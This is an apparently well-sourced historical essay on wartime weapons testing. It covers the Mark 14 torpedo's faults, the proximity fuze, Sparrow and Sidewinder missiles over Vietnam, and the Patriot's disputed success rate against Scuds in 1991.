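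Newport checked the depth with a recorder in the exercise head. The recorder also measured pressure, and it happened to sit where its reading was too low by almost the same amount as that of the torpedo's own depth mechanism. The two instruments therefore gave matching readings, and the torpedo seemed to be running at the right depth. Testing the recorder in a tank would not have exposed the error, which appears only when water is flowing past. Newport sometimes fired torpedoes through nets, which show the true depth. But nets drift in a current, so when the two methods disagreed, the testers believed the recorder.

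The Bureau had also made the warheads heavier without adding the same weight to the exercise heads, so live torpedoes ran even deeper. During practice firings, crews set torpedoes to pass under the target ship anyway, and nobody measured how far under it they went.

There had been warnings. In 1938, half the torpedoes in a destroyer exercise off California failed, and many came up covered in mud from a seabed 90 feet down. The officer the Bureau sent to investigate put more weight on signs of poor maintenance. In October 1941, tests at Newport suggested a depth error of four feet, but the station didn't tell the submarine commands.

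Lockwood had recently taken over the submarines based in Western Australia when he ordered his own tests in June 1942. His men fitted a torpedo with an exercise head that weighed the same as the warhead, set it to run at 10 feet and fired it through a net. HistoryNet reports that it cut the net at 25 feet. The next day two more torpedoes ran 8 and 11 feet too deep. The three errors average about 11 feet. These shots revealed more than years of firings at Newport because the depth of a hole in a net can be measured without relying on water pressure, although three shots are normally too few to establish much.

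The Bureau criticised Lockwood's methods and accepted the result only after Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened. It told the fleet about the 10-foot error on 1 August 1942, after Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes.

### Exploding too soon

Deep running had been hiding problems with the magnetic exploder. Early in 1942 the Bureau advised crews to set their torpedoes to pass 10 feet below the keel. Because of the depth error, the torpedoes passed about 20 feet below, where the exploder might not react, so it was easy to blame the exploder's failures on depth or poor aim. Sometimes the error even helped, because a torpedo aimed at a ship's side could run underneath and explode magnetically, and the captain would report a hit.

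When crews corrected the depth, torpedoes approached ships from the side, closer to the surface, and entered the ship's magnetic field some distance from the hull. Some then exploded as much as 50 feet short. Through a periscope this could look like a hit, so nobody knew how often it happened. Submariners estimated that it happened on about 10% of shots, while the Bureau, working from combat reports, said no more than 2%.

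Results on a single day could be much worse than either average. On 9 April 1943 the *Tunny* fired all ten of its tubes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Seven of the torpedoes would have hit, according to Cox, but they exploded early and only slightly damaged one carrier.

The torpedo station at Newport had reported unexplained premature explosions in 1939. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and told the Bureau that the station's engineers were not testing the exploder properly. The Bureau ordered corrections, but they weren't enough.

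During the war the Bureau proposed new power supplies, a longer arming distance and complicated settings for different latitudes. According to NavWeaps, many captains just wanted to disconnect the magnetic part, and when their commanders refused permission, some did it secretly once out of sight of land. Some then exaggerated the size of their targets in their reports to explain why they had used more than one torpedo. As a result, the Bureau could no longer rely on the reports to show which exploders were in use or what they had achieved.

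Lockwood, by now in command at Pearl Harbor, took the argument to Washington. He told a conference of submarine officers that if the Bureau couldn't supply torpedoes that would hit and explode, the Navy should design a boat hook to "rip the plates off a target's side". Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal* recounts that the Bureau's chief, Admiral William Blandy, accused Lockwood of trying to discredit the Bureau. Lockwood then showed the Pacific Fleet's commander, Chester Nimitz, his captains' reports and decoded Japanese messages that mentioned premature explosions. Nimitz ordered the magnetic exploders disconnected on 24 June 1943. (Rowland and Boyd give 24 July, but Blazich, Cox and Milford all give the June date.) The submarines in the south-west Pacific kept using the magnetic exploders for at least another five months, because their commander, Ralph Christie, had helped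 develop them and still believed in them.

### Failing on a perfect hit

The premature explosions stopped, but every torpedo then depended on the contact pistol, which was also faulty. On 24 July 1943 the *Tinosa* crippled a large Japanese tanker and then fired at it from an almost ideal position. Eleven torpedoes hit without exploding. The captain took his last one back to Pearl Harbor for examination.

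The official statistics had not shown this problem. A report from the Pacific submarine command in mid-1943 listed more than 600 hits and only nine failures of the contact pistol. At that rate, about 1.5%, the chance of eleven independent failures in a row was around 1 in 10²⁰. The report was badly wrong, because a torpedo that struck and didn't explode was easy to record as a miss. The *Tinosa*'s shots were also far more likely to fail than most, because the pistol failed most often when the torpedo hit squarely.

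Lockwood's staff demonstrated this in August. They fired live torpedoes at an underwater cliff in Hawaii until one failed, then recovered it and took it apart, at some risk to themselves. They also dropped dummy warheads 90 feet onto steel plates. The warheads hit at about 45 knots, the speed of a Mark 14, so the staff could repeat the test cheaply and as often as they liked. At the same time, the Bureau fired torpedoes at armour plates in Chesapeake Bay and reached the same conclusion.

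The firing pins moved upwards, at right angles to the torpedo's path. In a square hit, the sudden stop threw the pins and the block that carried them against their guides. The guides bent, and the pins then struck the cap too weakly or missed it. The same mechanism had worked at 33.5 knots, but the Mark 14 ran at 46.3 knots. The force of a collision rises roughly with the square of the speed, so the guides had to withstand (46.3 / 33.5)² ≈ 1.9 times as much force. Hits at an angle put less force on the guides, and for a while captains got better results by aiming for them.

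Workshops at Pearl Harbor made the moving parts lighter, and the Bureau adopted the change and added a stronger spring. By early 1944 the Mark 14 was reliable, and with later modifications it stayed in service until 1980.

In 1942, the first full year of the war, the Pacific submarines were far from sinking one ship per torpedo. They fired 1,442 torpedoes and claimed 211 sinkings. Damage assessment, which means finding out what an attack hit and how badly, was difficult from a submerged submarine, and Japanese records later reduced the total to 109. That is about 13 torpedoes for each ship sunk. Many of the shots would have missed with any torpedo, and some of the torpedoes were older models, so the exploder and the depth gear weren't responsible for the whole difference.

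### How much was the Bureau to blame?

The Bureau had some good excuses. It developed the torpedo during the Depression, when live tests would have used up weapons the fleet couldn't replace. Each fault made the next one hard to see. The combat reports were favourable, and they varied so much that human error was a reasonable explanation. Some captains reported hits with over 60% of their torpedoes and others with under 10%, using the same equipment in the same waters. Milford thinks submariners exaggerated how much they had done without help, and points out that the Bureau acted promptly once it understood the problem with the contact pistol. German torpedoes had nearly the same faults, and the German navy's commander had four senior officers court-martialled.

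*A New Perspective* goes further and argues that later exploders vindicate the Bureau. By October 1944 the Bureau had a version of the Mark 6 with electric detonators and fewer moving parts, and by 1945 it had a new magnetic model. These show that the Bureau kept working, but they came after the worst of the failures. Pacific submarines had stopped using the magnetic feature by then, so the improved versions were untested in combat.

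None of this excuses the delay in testing torpedoes by firing them through a net or at a solid object. Both tests cost little compared with the torpedoes that submarines were wasting, and both gave clear results within days. Blandy accepted this in a directive to Newport, writing that much of the wartime repair work "could and should have been accomplished years ago". He also forbade adopting any torpedo device that had not passed a test under conditions close to battle.

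### A radio inside a shell

Before the proximity fuze, most heavy anti-aircraft shells carried clockwork time fuzes. Gunners estimated how long the shell would take to reach the aircraft and set the fuze to match. For a shell travelling at 2,000 feet per second, an error of a twentieth of a second moved the burst 100 feet, and fragments from a 5-inch shell were dangerous only to about 70 feet.

The proximity fuze removed the need to guess. It sent out a continuous radio signal, and an aircraft reflected some of it back. Because the shell and the aircraft were moving relative to each other, the reflection had a slightly different frequency, and the two signals combined to make a low-frequency ripple. The ripple grew stronger as the shell approached, and at about 70 feet it was strong enough to trip an electronic switch and fire the detonator. The shell's body served as the aerial, which made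 the fuze most sensitive to the sides, where most of the fragments would go.

The fuze's radio had five vacuum tubes and had to fit in a space about the size of a pint milk bottle. It had to survive an acceleration of 20,000 times gravity in the gun and then spinning nearly 500 times a second in flight. British scientists had thought of such a fuze but doubted that anyone could build one for shells during the war. In August 1940 an American government research committee gave the job to a group led by the physicist Merle Tuve. The group later became the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University.

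### Testing the fuze

Tuve's group first tested the vacuum tubes, the part of the fuze most likely to break. They dropped hearing-aid tubes onto concrete, spun them in centrifuges and then fired them straight up from a home-made gun in a farmyard. The shells fell back into the field, where the group could dig up each tube and see what had failed. When complete fuzes exploded too early in trials at the Navy's Dahlgren proving ground in late 1941, the engineers suspected electrical interference between two filaments in one tube and switched to a tube with only one filament.

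The Bureau had set a target of 50% reliability, far below its usual standards. On 29 January 1942, 52% of a batch from a trial assembly line exploded correctly above the water at the end of a five-mile flight, and the Bureau ordered pilot production. The low target made sense for the fuze because a gun that fires a dud can fire again within seconds, whereas a torpedo that fails may warn the target and reveal the submarine. *A New Perspective* compares this 50% with the magnetic exploder's one success in two live trials. The percentages match, but the Bureau stopped live trials of the exploder at that point, while the fuze trials had barely started.

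In April, gunners fired at a full-size aircraft hanging from a balloon, because a shell that exploded above water might still burst in the wrong place beside an aeroplane. In August the cruiser *Cleveland* fired at radio-controlled aircraft in Chesapeake Bay. The Navy had planned several days of shooting, but the ship destroyed all three available drones with four proximity bursts. Rowland and Boyd say this took one day, but Chanter, Chen and colleagues say in *12 Aug 1942* that the first two drones took ten shells and the third fell the next morning. According to NavWeaps, no gunner had hit one of these drones before.

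The demonstration was impressive, but three successes in three attempts show only that the true success rate is probably at least 37%, at 95% confidence, because 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. Each attempt was an engagement in which the ship could fire several shells, so the results are even weaker evidence of how often a single fuze worked. The *Cleveland* also used early fuzes, which might be better or worse than the ones a factory would make in the following months.

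Continued testing filled this gap. In October 1942 factories delivered about 500 fuzes a day to an ammunition depot in California. Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the VT Fuze* (VT stood for "variable time", a cover name) records that the depot sent a tenth of them back across the country to be test-fired at Dahlgren. One day's sample of 50 shots could measure a success rate of around 70% to within about 13 percentage points. At the same sampling rate, having the first 5,000 shells ready for the Pacific would have meant about 550 test shots, enough to narrow the margin to about 4 points. The daily samples could also catch a bad batch before it reached a ship. Quality did vary, and one supplier made two million tubes so uneven that the programme set them aside.

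The Bureau committed more than $50 million to production before anyone fired a fuze at a real target, but it kept checking the fuzes it was buying.

### Results in combat

The cruiser *Helena* shot down a Japanese dive bomber with its second salvo of proximity shells on 5 January 1943. That year, American ships fired 36,370 shells from 5-inch guns. About 9,100 of them had proximity fuzes and accounted for 51% of the aircraft shot down. Per shell, that makes them

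(51 / 9,100) ÷ (49 / 27,270) ≈ 3.1

times as effective as the rest. The Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes* also gives a ratio of about three to one, and Rowland and Boyd say that improvements later raised it to about four. Crews chose when to use the new shells, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but the difference is large. New fuzes worked 70% to 80% of the time. Even at the original 50% target, they would still have been about twice as good as time fuzes.

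In the last four weeks of Germany's main flying-bomb campaign against London in 1944, the guns destroyed a rising share of the bombs they engaged, from 24% to 79%, as proximity shells became more common. The guns had only recently moved to the coast, so practice probably helped too. Naval Gazing (2020) notes that the Army's official history found only limited use of the proximity fuze in the Battle of the Bulge before January 1945, so General Patton went too far when he credited it with winning the battle.

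The fuze also had faults, and some reached the fleet. Its batteries could fail within three months in the tropics, and when gunners aimed low at torpedo bombers, reflections from the waves could set off the shell. By May 1944 the engineers had a longer-lasting battery and a circuit that was less sensitive to wave reflections. They had tested the safety switch for a British version only at higher spin rates than the guns produced, and it didn't work in the real shells. This was much like testing a contact pistol at the wrong speed, but the engineers found the mistake and changed both the switch and the test.

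### Two kinds of secrecy

The fuze was at least as secret as the magnetic exploder. Most factory workers didn't know what they were making, and even the word "proximity" was classified. For about two years the military used the fuze almost entirely over water, so that the enemy couldn't recover a dud. This secrecy seems to have been worthwhile, because jamming was a realistic threat and Germany and Japan never countered or copied the fuze.

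The proximity fuze was also secret, but the people who could find its faults knew about it. Five companies tried to make the tubes, and several universities worked on the design. Three scientists from Tuve's laboratory became naval officers and travelled with the first shipment to teach the crews, and combat experience in the Pacific guided changes to the fuze. The Newport station had designed, built and tested nearly all the Navy's torpedoes since 1923, and the crews who might have corrected its mistakes didn't know that the exploder existed. Tuve's laboratory also ran its own quality control, so its testing wasn't fully independent. But anyone watching at Dahlgren could see whether a shell burst in the right place, while Newport relied on an instrument with the same error as the torpedo.

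The fuze was also cheaper to test, and its programme had a wartime budget. Even at the early price of $732 each, a day's sample of 50 fuzes cost less than four torpedoes. It is hard to say from these two cases how much of the difference came from openness and how much from being able to afford more test shots.

Other secret projects suggest that isolation was a choice. In 1937 the Navy's research laboratory disclosed all its radar work to the Army and Bell Telephone Laboratories, and the Bureau of Ordnance itself brought in three outside companies to develop secret aiming equipment for ships' guns. Japan's Type 93 torpedo was so secret that most sailors on ships carrying it didn't know it ran on pure oxygen. The Japanese navy nevertheless fired it repeatedly at real target ships before the war, and it was far more reliable in combat than the Mark 14.

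## Air-to-air missiles over Vietnam

When American fighters first met North Vietnam's Soviet-designed MiGs in 1965, they relied mainly on two missiles, the radar-guided Sparrow and the heat-seeking Sidewinder. The hit rates attributed to pre-war tests were 71% for the Sparrow and 65% for the Sidewinder. Over the next three years of combat, about 8% of the Sparrows fired and 15% of the Sidewinders shot down their targets.

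### What each missile needed from the pilot

The Sparrow followed the fighter's radar signals as they reflected off the target. *All the Missiles Work* (Fino, 2015) explains that the missile and target will collide if the target stays in the same direction from the missile while the distance between them shrinks. A receiver in the missile measured any change in that direction, and the missile moved its fins to cancel the change.

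Radar guidance worked in cloud, in darkness and from any side of the target, but the crew had to find the target on radar, lock onto it, set several switches and then hold the lock until the missile arrived. If the lock broke, the missile veered off course. Reflections from the ground could hide a low-flying target.

The Sidewinder's sensor detected the heat of a jet's exhaust, so it needed no radar lock. But the pilot had to get behind the target, inside a cone about 30 degrees wide. *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015) puts the cone's length at about 2.3 nautical miles at high altitude and less than one at low altitude. A target could escape by turning hard, even after launch.

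The Air Force had its own missile, the Falcon, in radar and heat-seeking versions. It had to fit inside an interceptor's weapons bay, which left room for a warhead of only 2.8 pounds, later increased to five. The Sparrow's warhead weighed 65 pounds. The Falcon had no proximity fuze, so it had to strike the target to explode. The heat-seeking version used in Vietnam carried so little coolant for its sensor that the pilot had to fire within two minutes of arming it.

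The Sparrow and the Sidewinder had proximity fuzes, but these could have reacted to the launching fighter. Pilots therefore had to stay at least 3,000 feet from the target, roughly the maximum useful range of a cannon. Few people noticed at the time that a fighter without a gun would have no weapon for closer targets.

### Why planners dropped the gun

In an Air Force training lecture of April 1948, quoted by Fino, the lecturer argued that jets had become too fast for guns. Even with the latest gunsight, a pilot would have to come within 800 yards of the target, while a missile could kill from 10,000 feet. The lecturer's example was a fighter trying to catch a bomber, because the Air Force and Navy expected to defend against Soviet bombers. They expected these to fly high and straight, without escorts, because no fighter had the fuel to come so far.

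Tests of the Sparrow missile in August 1955 convinced the Navy engineers designing the F-4 Phantom that missiles would do better than cannon, and by 1957 they had removed the gun from the design. Missiles weighed less than the guns they replaced, kept an expensive aircraft further from the enemy and gave the crew less to do. The Air Force then bought the F-4 too. It did not ask for a gun, although it requested seven other changes, including softer tyres and a bigger oxygen supply.

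Some officers objected to fighters without guns. Richard Catledge, then a colonel at the Pentagon, prepared a briefing on why fighters needed them and took it to General William Momyer, who dominated the Air Staff. By Catledge's account, Momyer beat on his desk and said, "There will be a gun in the F-4 over my dead body."

The case against guns was reasonable if the enemy was a bomber. But American pilots had spent the Korean War fighting small, agile MiGs, and by the early 1960s the Soviet Union was relying more on long-range missiles than on bombers.

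### Where the 71% came from

The figures of 71% and 65% are hard to trace to a test. Angevine (2020), in *Adapting to Disruption*, and Stillion both repeat them, citing Marshall Michel's 1997 history *Clashes*. Angevine also cites a 2011 essay by the defence analyst Pierre Sprey. Neither Angevine nor Stillion cites the test report. The numbers may well be right, but the sources cited for them were written about thirty years or more after the tests.

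The test conditions would explain such high scores. Angevine reports that almost all the tests used drones that flew high and didn't manoeuvre, and that many of the drones carried equipment that made them show up more strongly on radar. Crews stored and handled the test missiles with great care. When a missile failed, testers blamed poor maintenance or a badly run test, much as the Bureau of Ordnance had blamed submarine captains. Angevine calls the tests behind the 71% operational, but a drone that flies straight doesn't try to evade a missile as an enemy pilot would. The Sparrow had scored even higher, between 80% and 90%, in the earlier developmental tests.

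Documents from the time report worse results. In the first eight months of 1956, the Air Force launched 48 Falcons, and only seven intercepted their targets. An evaluation that year gave each Falcon a 25% chance of a hit, or a 58% chance of at least one hit from a salvo of three (1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58). In 1964, an Air Force squadron evaluating the F-4 planned 46 Sparrow shots but launched only four, and the scoring equipment failed on all four. It launched no Sidewinders. The evaluators still concluded that the aircraft's air-to-air capability was "somewhat apparent".

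The Navy also had a warning about low altitude seven years before the fighting began. In *Summary of Navy Study Program for F4H-1 and F8U-3 Weapon Systems*, Loughmiller, Ryon and colleagues (1958) calculated the positions from which an F-4 could attack with Sparrow missiles. They assumed a target the size of a B-47 bomber, flying straight, and perfect guidance from the fighter's controllers. At 1,000 feet, against a target as fast as the fighter, they found almost no chance of a successful attack from the front. When they allowed 27 seconds for the crew to lock on and correct its aim, the fighter could attack only from a small zone to the target's side and rear. They also thought their radar data for low altitude was optimistic.

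### What was secret, and from whom

The public knew about the missiles and could read a maker's claim about them, but could not read the Navy's calculations or the combat analysis. In 1958 an executive at Hughes, which made the Falcon, told the *New York Times* that a new version could "destroy an enemy H-bomber in any kind of weather". The Navy classified Loughmiller's study as Confidential and limited it to the Defense Department. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group's *Air-to-Air Encounters in Southeast Asia* (1967) was the first volume of an official study known as Project Red Baron. It carried a warning about the espionage laws and later an exemption from routine declassification.

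Secrecy does not explain why the services themselves expected so much, since they had the Falcon results and the 1958 study and knew how their own tests worked. Some information was missing because nobody had produced it, not because it was classified. As late as 1969 the Navy still needed complete charts of the ranges and angles from which its main missiles could hit a target. It also had yet to obtain a full set of technical data for the Sparrow from the manufacturer, Raytheon.

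### Results in combat

Higby's *Promise and Reality* (2005) counts 321 radar-guided missiles fired during Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing campaign against North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968. Nearly all were Sparrows, and they scored 26 kills, a rate of 8.1%. Angevine gives about 330 shots and 27 kills.

An F-4 normally carried four Sparrows. If each has an 8% chance of a kill, the chance that at least one succeeds is

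1 − 0.92⁴ ≈ 28%.

A fighter that fired all four of its Sparrows had about a 28% chance of a kill. If each missile had hit at the promised rate of 71%, the chance would have been more than 99%. A commander who wanted a 90% chance of a kill would have needed 28 Sparrows, the full load of seven aircraft. The 28% estimate is probably too high, because it treats the shots as independent, and a faulty radar on the fighter would spoil all four.

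The Falcon did so badly that the Air Force began replacing it within three months. The Air Force had wired its newest model of F-4 to carry Falcons and not Sidewinders, so mechanics had to rewire every aircraft.

American fighters shot down 118 MiGs between 1965 and 1968 and lost 55 aircraft, a ratio of 2.1 to 1. In the last years of the Korean War, the Air Force's ratio had been almost 14 to 1.

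### The Ault review

In July 1968 the head of the Navy ordered Captain Frank Ault to find out why the missiles performed so poorly. Ault's team visited factories, depots, carriers and squadrons and identified just over 200 problems. Its findings appeared in Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969). The Navy and Air Force had fired almost 600 missiles in about 560 engagements since June 1965, with roughly one kill for every ten firing attempts. Between the team's first and last meetings, the Navy fired another 12 Sparrows without a kill.

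The most useful part of the review is its breakdown of Sparrow shots by stage. A missile's kill probability is the product of its success rates at each stage.

| Stage that has to succeed | New missiles in production tests | Fleet firings in the United States | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter's missile control system and missile guidance | 72% | 37% | 34% |
| Rocket motor fires | 98% | 87% | 75% |
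| Crew makes no error | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| Fuze works | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| **All stages** | **57%** | **23%** | **13%** |

The overall combat success rate is higher than Higby's 8%, perhaps because the review used a different set of firings. Even new missiles in favourable tests succeeded only 57% of the time. The Sparrow's success rate then fell by 60% between these tests and ordinary firings in the United States, before any enemy was involved. Combat reduced the remaining rate by a little over 40%.

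The table also shows how much each improvement would have raised the total from 13%. It would have risen to 19% if crews in combat had made as few errors as those in the production tests, to 17% if motors had fired as reliably as new ones, and to 27% if the control system and guidance had worked as well as they did in new equipment.

### Why the shots failed

Some of the problems began in manufacturing. Ault's team found high failure rates in the electronics of both the Sparrow and the F-4's newest radar system, which ran for only five to ten hours between failures. The Navy had planned studies to make both more reliable but had cut them back for lack of money. The team blamed the Navy's contracts as much as the manufacturers, because the contracts set quality goals rather than requirements. Raytheon and the other manufacturers delivered roughly the quality the Navy specified and paid for.

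Storage and handling also damaged the missiles. A bomb usually flies once, but an unfired missile returns to the carrier and flies again, sometimes dozens of times. Fins, wings and connectors were damaged or wore out, and parts deteriorated in transit because of poor containers. The crews that loaded missiles often handled bombs too, and Naval Air Systems Command observed that "missiles treated like bombs frequently perform like bombs." A ship that sent a faulty Sparrow for repair waited 270 to 296 days for a working one, and about 31% of the guidance units were in this process at any time.

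A quarter of the Sparrow missiles fired in combat failed to ignite. This was mainly because engineers had designed the missile to slide off a rail, but the F-4 pushed it away from the aircraft before lighting the motor. This method required extra connections, which made it complicated and unreliable.

Many missiles that did ignite had little chance of hitting, because crews fired them from outside the permitted range and angle. On an instrumented range in California, experienced pilots took about half of their simulated shots from outside these limits. The F-4's computer calculated the limits for a high-flying bomber, so pilots had to judge them by eye against a turning fighter at low altitude. They also had to look down at their displays while trying to watch an enemy outside. After the crew committed to a Sparrow shot, the radar and missile needed another 5.2 seconds before launch. A fighter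 at 500 knots covers about 4,400 feet in that time, enough to bring it inside the missile's minimum range.

The rules on identification made this worse. On a typical day a few MiGs flew among hundreds of American aircraft, and the electronic equipment for identifying friendly aircraft often broke down, so an aircraft that gave no reply was quite likely to be American. Commanders sometimes required crews to see the target before firing, and many crews preferred to anyway. Stillion estimates that a pilot who hadn't been told where to look would probably not notice an approaching aircraft until it was two or three miles away, so the Sparrow's longer range was mostly useless.

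Higby's figures give little support to the idea that the rules held back a good missile. Over the whole war, American crews fired 61 radar-guided missiles from beyond visual range and scored two kills, or 3%. The other 536 shots produced 54 kills, or 10%. The long-range shots are too few to prove that the Sparrow did worse at a distance, but they show no sign that it did better.

### Topgun and the other remedies

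Project Red Baron found that aircrews who were shot down rarely saw their attacker, and that few had ever practised against a small, agile fighter, according to Torch's *Findings in the Project Red Baron Report*. The study recommended training against captured enemy aircraft or realistic substitutes. A standard six-month Air Force training period included more than 100 practice missions against ground targets and only six against other aircraft, and safety rules limited how hard pilots could turn.

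The Air Force paid more attention to Red Baron's finding about surprise and looked for technical solutions. In 1967 it fitted some F-4s with gun pods, which scored four kills in their first eight uses. It also bought a new F-4 model with a built-in gun. Robin Olds, a celebrated Air Force pilot, had wanted a gun but opposed the pods. Balloons to Drones recounts that hardly any of his pilots had ever fired at an aerial target, and that he expected them to rush into dogfights and lose.

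Ault's team recommended a school for fighter tactics, and the Navy opened it at Miramar, California, within months. The school, known as Topgun, trained crews against aircraft similar to MiGs in size and performance. Its instructors, experienced combat pilots, also taught students to avoid the Sparrow and use the Sidewinder. More than 200 naval aviators had taken the course by mid-1972, and they returned to their squadrons to teach others.

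The team also asked for an instrumented range on each coast, where crews could learn afterwards whether a simulated shot had been within limits. It wanted every fighter to fire a live missile at least once a year, because some squadrons had gone to war with aircraft that had never fired one. It also wanted the Navy to stop adding features to its missiles and concentrate on making the existing ones reliable.

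Redesigned missiles had mixed results in combat. A Sparrow with a shorter minimum range entered service in August 1968, but only 34 of 281 shots (12%) produced a kill. The Navy's improved Sidewinder, the AIM-9G, scored 23 kills in 50 shots (46%). The Air Force developed its own version, the AIM-9J, which did well in highly controlled tests but got four kills in 31 attempted launches in combat. The Air Force asked for the Navy's version but couldn't use it because it didn't fit Air Force launchers and electronics.

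### Was it training, technology or radar?

The Navy did much better when the air war resumed in 1972. Over the last 13 months of major operations, its F-4s shot down 24 MiGs and lost two aircraft, a ratio of 12 to 1. The Air Force shot down 48 and lost 24, or 2 to 1. Two more losses would have halved the Navy's ratio, so it is only a rough measure, but the difference between the services is still large.

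Angevine thinks training mattered most. Air Force crews interviewed after the war gave training as the first reason for the Navy's success, and Navy pilots said the real MiGs were easier to fight than their instructors.

But the Navy also had a better missile. It used Sidewinders for 23 of its 24 kills, while the Air Force used Sparrows for 30 of its 48. Firing two AIM-9G Sidewinders gave about a 71% chance of at least one kill, while firing two Sparrows gave about 21%, based on their 1971–73 rate of 11% per missile. The Navy relied on the Sidewinder partly because Topgun had taught its crews which missile to trust. In 1972 an Air Force general reported that Air Force crews still considered the Sparrow the better missile.

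Others point to radar coverage and the types of missions flown. HistoryNet says the Navy flew mainly near the coast, where radar ships with the call sign Red Crown could warn pilots and direct them towards MiGs. Air Force fighters more often flew as close escorts for bombers. About 65% of the Air Force's losses were aircraft fighting from a defensive position, compared with 20% for the Navy and Marines. The Air Force also had far less radar coverage inland, and Balloons to Drones' *Making a MiG-Killer* describes its radar stations as poorly connected and competing for pilots' attention.

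Warning pilots about MiGs helped the Air Force. In late July 1972 it opened a centre called Teaball, which combined radar data with intercepted enemy radio traffic and told pilots where the MiGs were. Its kill ratio then rose to almost 4 to 1. It lost six more aircraft to MiGs before the end of the war, at least three of them while Teaball was out of action.

But radar alone can't explain the Navy's improvement. The Red Crown ships received better radar in early 1967, but in the last 13 months of Rolling Thunder the Navy still shot down only nine MiGs for six losses. The main changes between then and 1972 were in the training and the Sidewinder. The Air Force seems to have reached a similar view. It formed its first squadron of mock enemies in October 1972, and in 1975 it started Red Flag, a series of large exercises meant to give pilots the experience of their first ten combat missions.

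### The Sparrow in 1991

By the Gulf War of 1991, engineers had replaced the Sparrow's vacuum tubes with solid-state electronics and given it a digital computer and a better seeker. Stillion reports that in fights that began beyond visual range, 22 of 28 Sparrows (79%) hit. That is higher than the 71% promised earlier, but it covers only engagements that ended in a kill, and it includes missiles that hit the debris of a target already destroyed.

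Higby counts 24 kills from the 88 Sparrows that American fighters fired in the 1991 Gulf War, or 27%. This is the fairer figure to compare with the 8% in Rolling Thunder. At these rates, four Sparrows would have had about a 72% chance of at least one kill, up from 28% in Rolling Thunder. Air Force F-15Cs did better than average, with 23 kills from 67 Sparrows (34%) and eight from 12 Sidewinders (67%). Navy and Marine fighters got one kill from 21 Sparrows.

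The missile accounted for only part of the improvement. Airborne radar aircraft identified the enemy in 27 of 33 engagements before the American fighters detected anything, which largely solved the identification problem that crews had faced over Vietnam. Higby adds that Iraqi pilots took no evasive action when a radar locked onto them, so in that respect they resembled the drones in the pre-war tests more than North Vietnamese MiG pilots.

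## Patriot missiles against Scuds in 1991

The 1991 Gulf War was the first war in which anyone used a missile defence system against ballistic missiles. Iraq launched 81 modified Scuds, nearly all at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and American and Israeli crews fired Patriot missiles at most of those heading for defended areas. During the war, American officials reported that Patriots had stopped almost every Scud they engaged. A year later the Army put the success rate at 59%, and Congress's auditors found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9% of engagements.

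### How the Patriot worked

The Army originally built the Patriot to shoot down aircraft. A ballistic missile is a harder target because its engine has shut off by the time it comes within range and its warhead is falling, so breaking the missile's body may not stop the warhead. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), testimony for the auditors' office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), described two upgrades the Army made to try to solve this. The first, finished in 1988, changed the software so that a Patriot battery could defend itself, but the battery still couldn't destroy an incoming warhead. The second, called PAC-2, added larger fragments and a faster fuze, meant to set off the Patriot next to the front of the incoming missile, where the warhead is.

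*Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) describes how a Patriot was meant to destroy a Scud. A radar on the ground tracked the two missiles, and a computer steered the Patriot up the Scud's path to meet it almost head-on. Close to the target, the Patriot's own small radar set off a warhead containing about 900 pellets, lethal to a distance of 5 to 10 metres. The missiles could approach each other at up to 3,500 metres per second, and at that speed they closed the last 10 metres in about three thousandths of a second. A Patriot that found no target blew itself up after a delay, so people watching from the ground or on television saw an explosion whether or not it had found a Scud.

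To double the Scud's range to about 600 km, Iraqi engineers cut the warhead from 1,000 kg to 300 kg and lengthened the fuel tanks. The modified missile came down at 2,000 to 2,200 metres per second, compared with 1,600 to 1,800 for the Soviet missile that the Patriot's PAC-2 version was designed to stop. It was also less stable and usually broke up on the way down, so the warhead arrived with debris trailing behind it. At least 45% of the 158 Patriots launched in the war went after debris or false targets, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*.

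The Army said PAC-2 had succeeded in all its engineering tests against missile targets. But in August 1990 the Patriot couldn't engage the Iraqi missile at all, and the Army had only three PAC-2 missiles. The Army and its contractors rewrote the software in less than a week and had 480 PAC-2 missiles by January. This schedule left little time to find out how the system would cope with a target that broke up in flight.

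### From 100% to 25%

The main record of the official claims is a chronology in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), a study for Congress. On 30 January 1991 General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, said that Patriots had engaged 33 Scuds and destroyed 33. On 15 February President George H. W. Bush told workers at a factory run by Raytheon, the Patriot's maker, that "Patriot is 41 for 42". Officials later lowered their claims in stages.

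| Date | Claimed success | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 1991 | 33 of 33 (100%) | Scud "destroyed" |
| 15 February 1991 | 41 of 42 (98%) | Scud "intercepted" |
| March 1991 | 45 of 47 (96%) | Scud "successfully intercepted" |
| December 1991 | Over 80% in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel | Warhead destroyed, disabled or diverted from the protected area |
| April 1992 | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel | Scud hit, but warhead not necessarily destroyed |
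| April 1992 | 25% overall | Warhead destroyed or disabled, with the Army's "high confidence" |

During the war, an "intercept" could mean little more than that the Patriot console had shown a probable kill, which it did when a missile exploded where the computer expected the target to be. Bush himself said that not every intercept meant total destruction. The Patriot office's chief engineer later told GAO that the system would still record a kill if the fuze went off at up to six times the required distance. At six times the distance, the pellets would spread over 36 times the area, so only about 1/36 as many would hit the Scud's warhead.

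By July 1991 the Pentagon had defined success as killing the Scud's warhead or diverting it. The Army later called diversion a "mission kill", meaning that the Scud caused no significant damage in the defended area. An intercept could therefore count as a success even if the warhead exploded elsewhere.

The April 1992 success rates of 70% over Saudi Arabia and 40% over Israel fit the overall rate of 59%. Patriots engaged about 28 Scuds over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel, so those rates give about 26 successes in 44 engagements. The House committee quotes a rate of 52% for Scuds destroyed. The difference of about three engagements may be the mission kills.

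### What the Army's evidence consisted of

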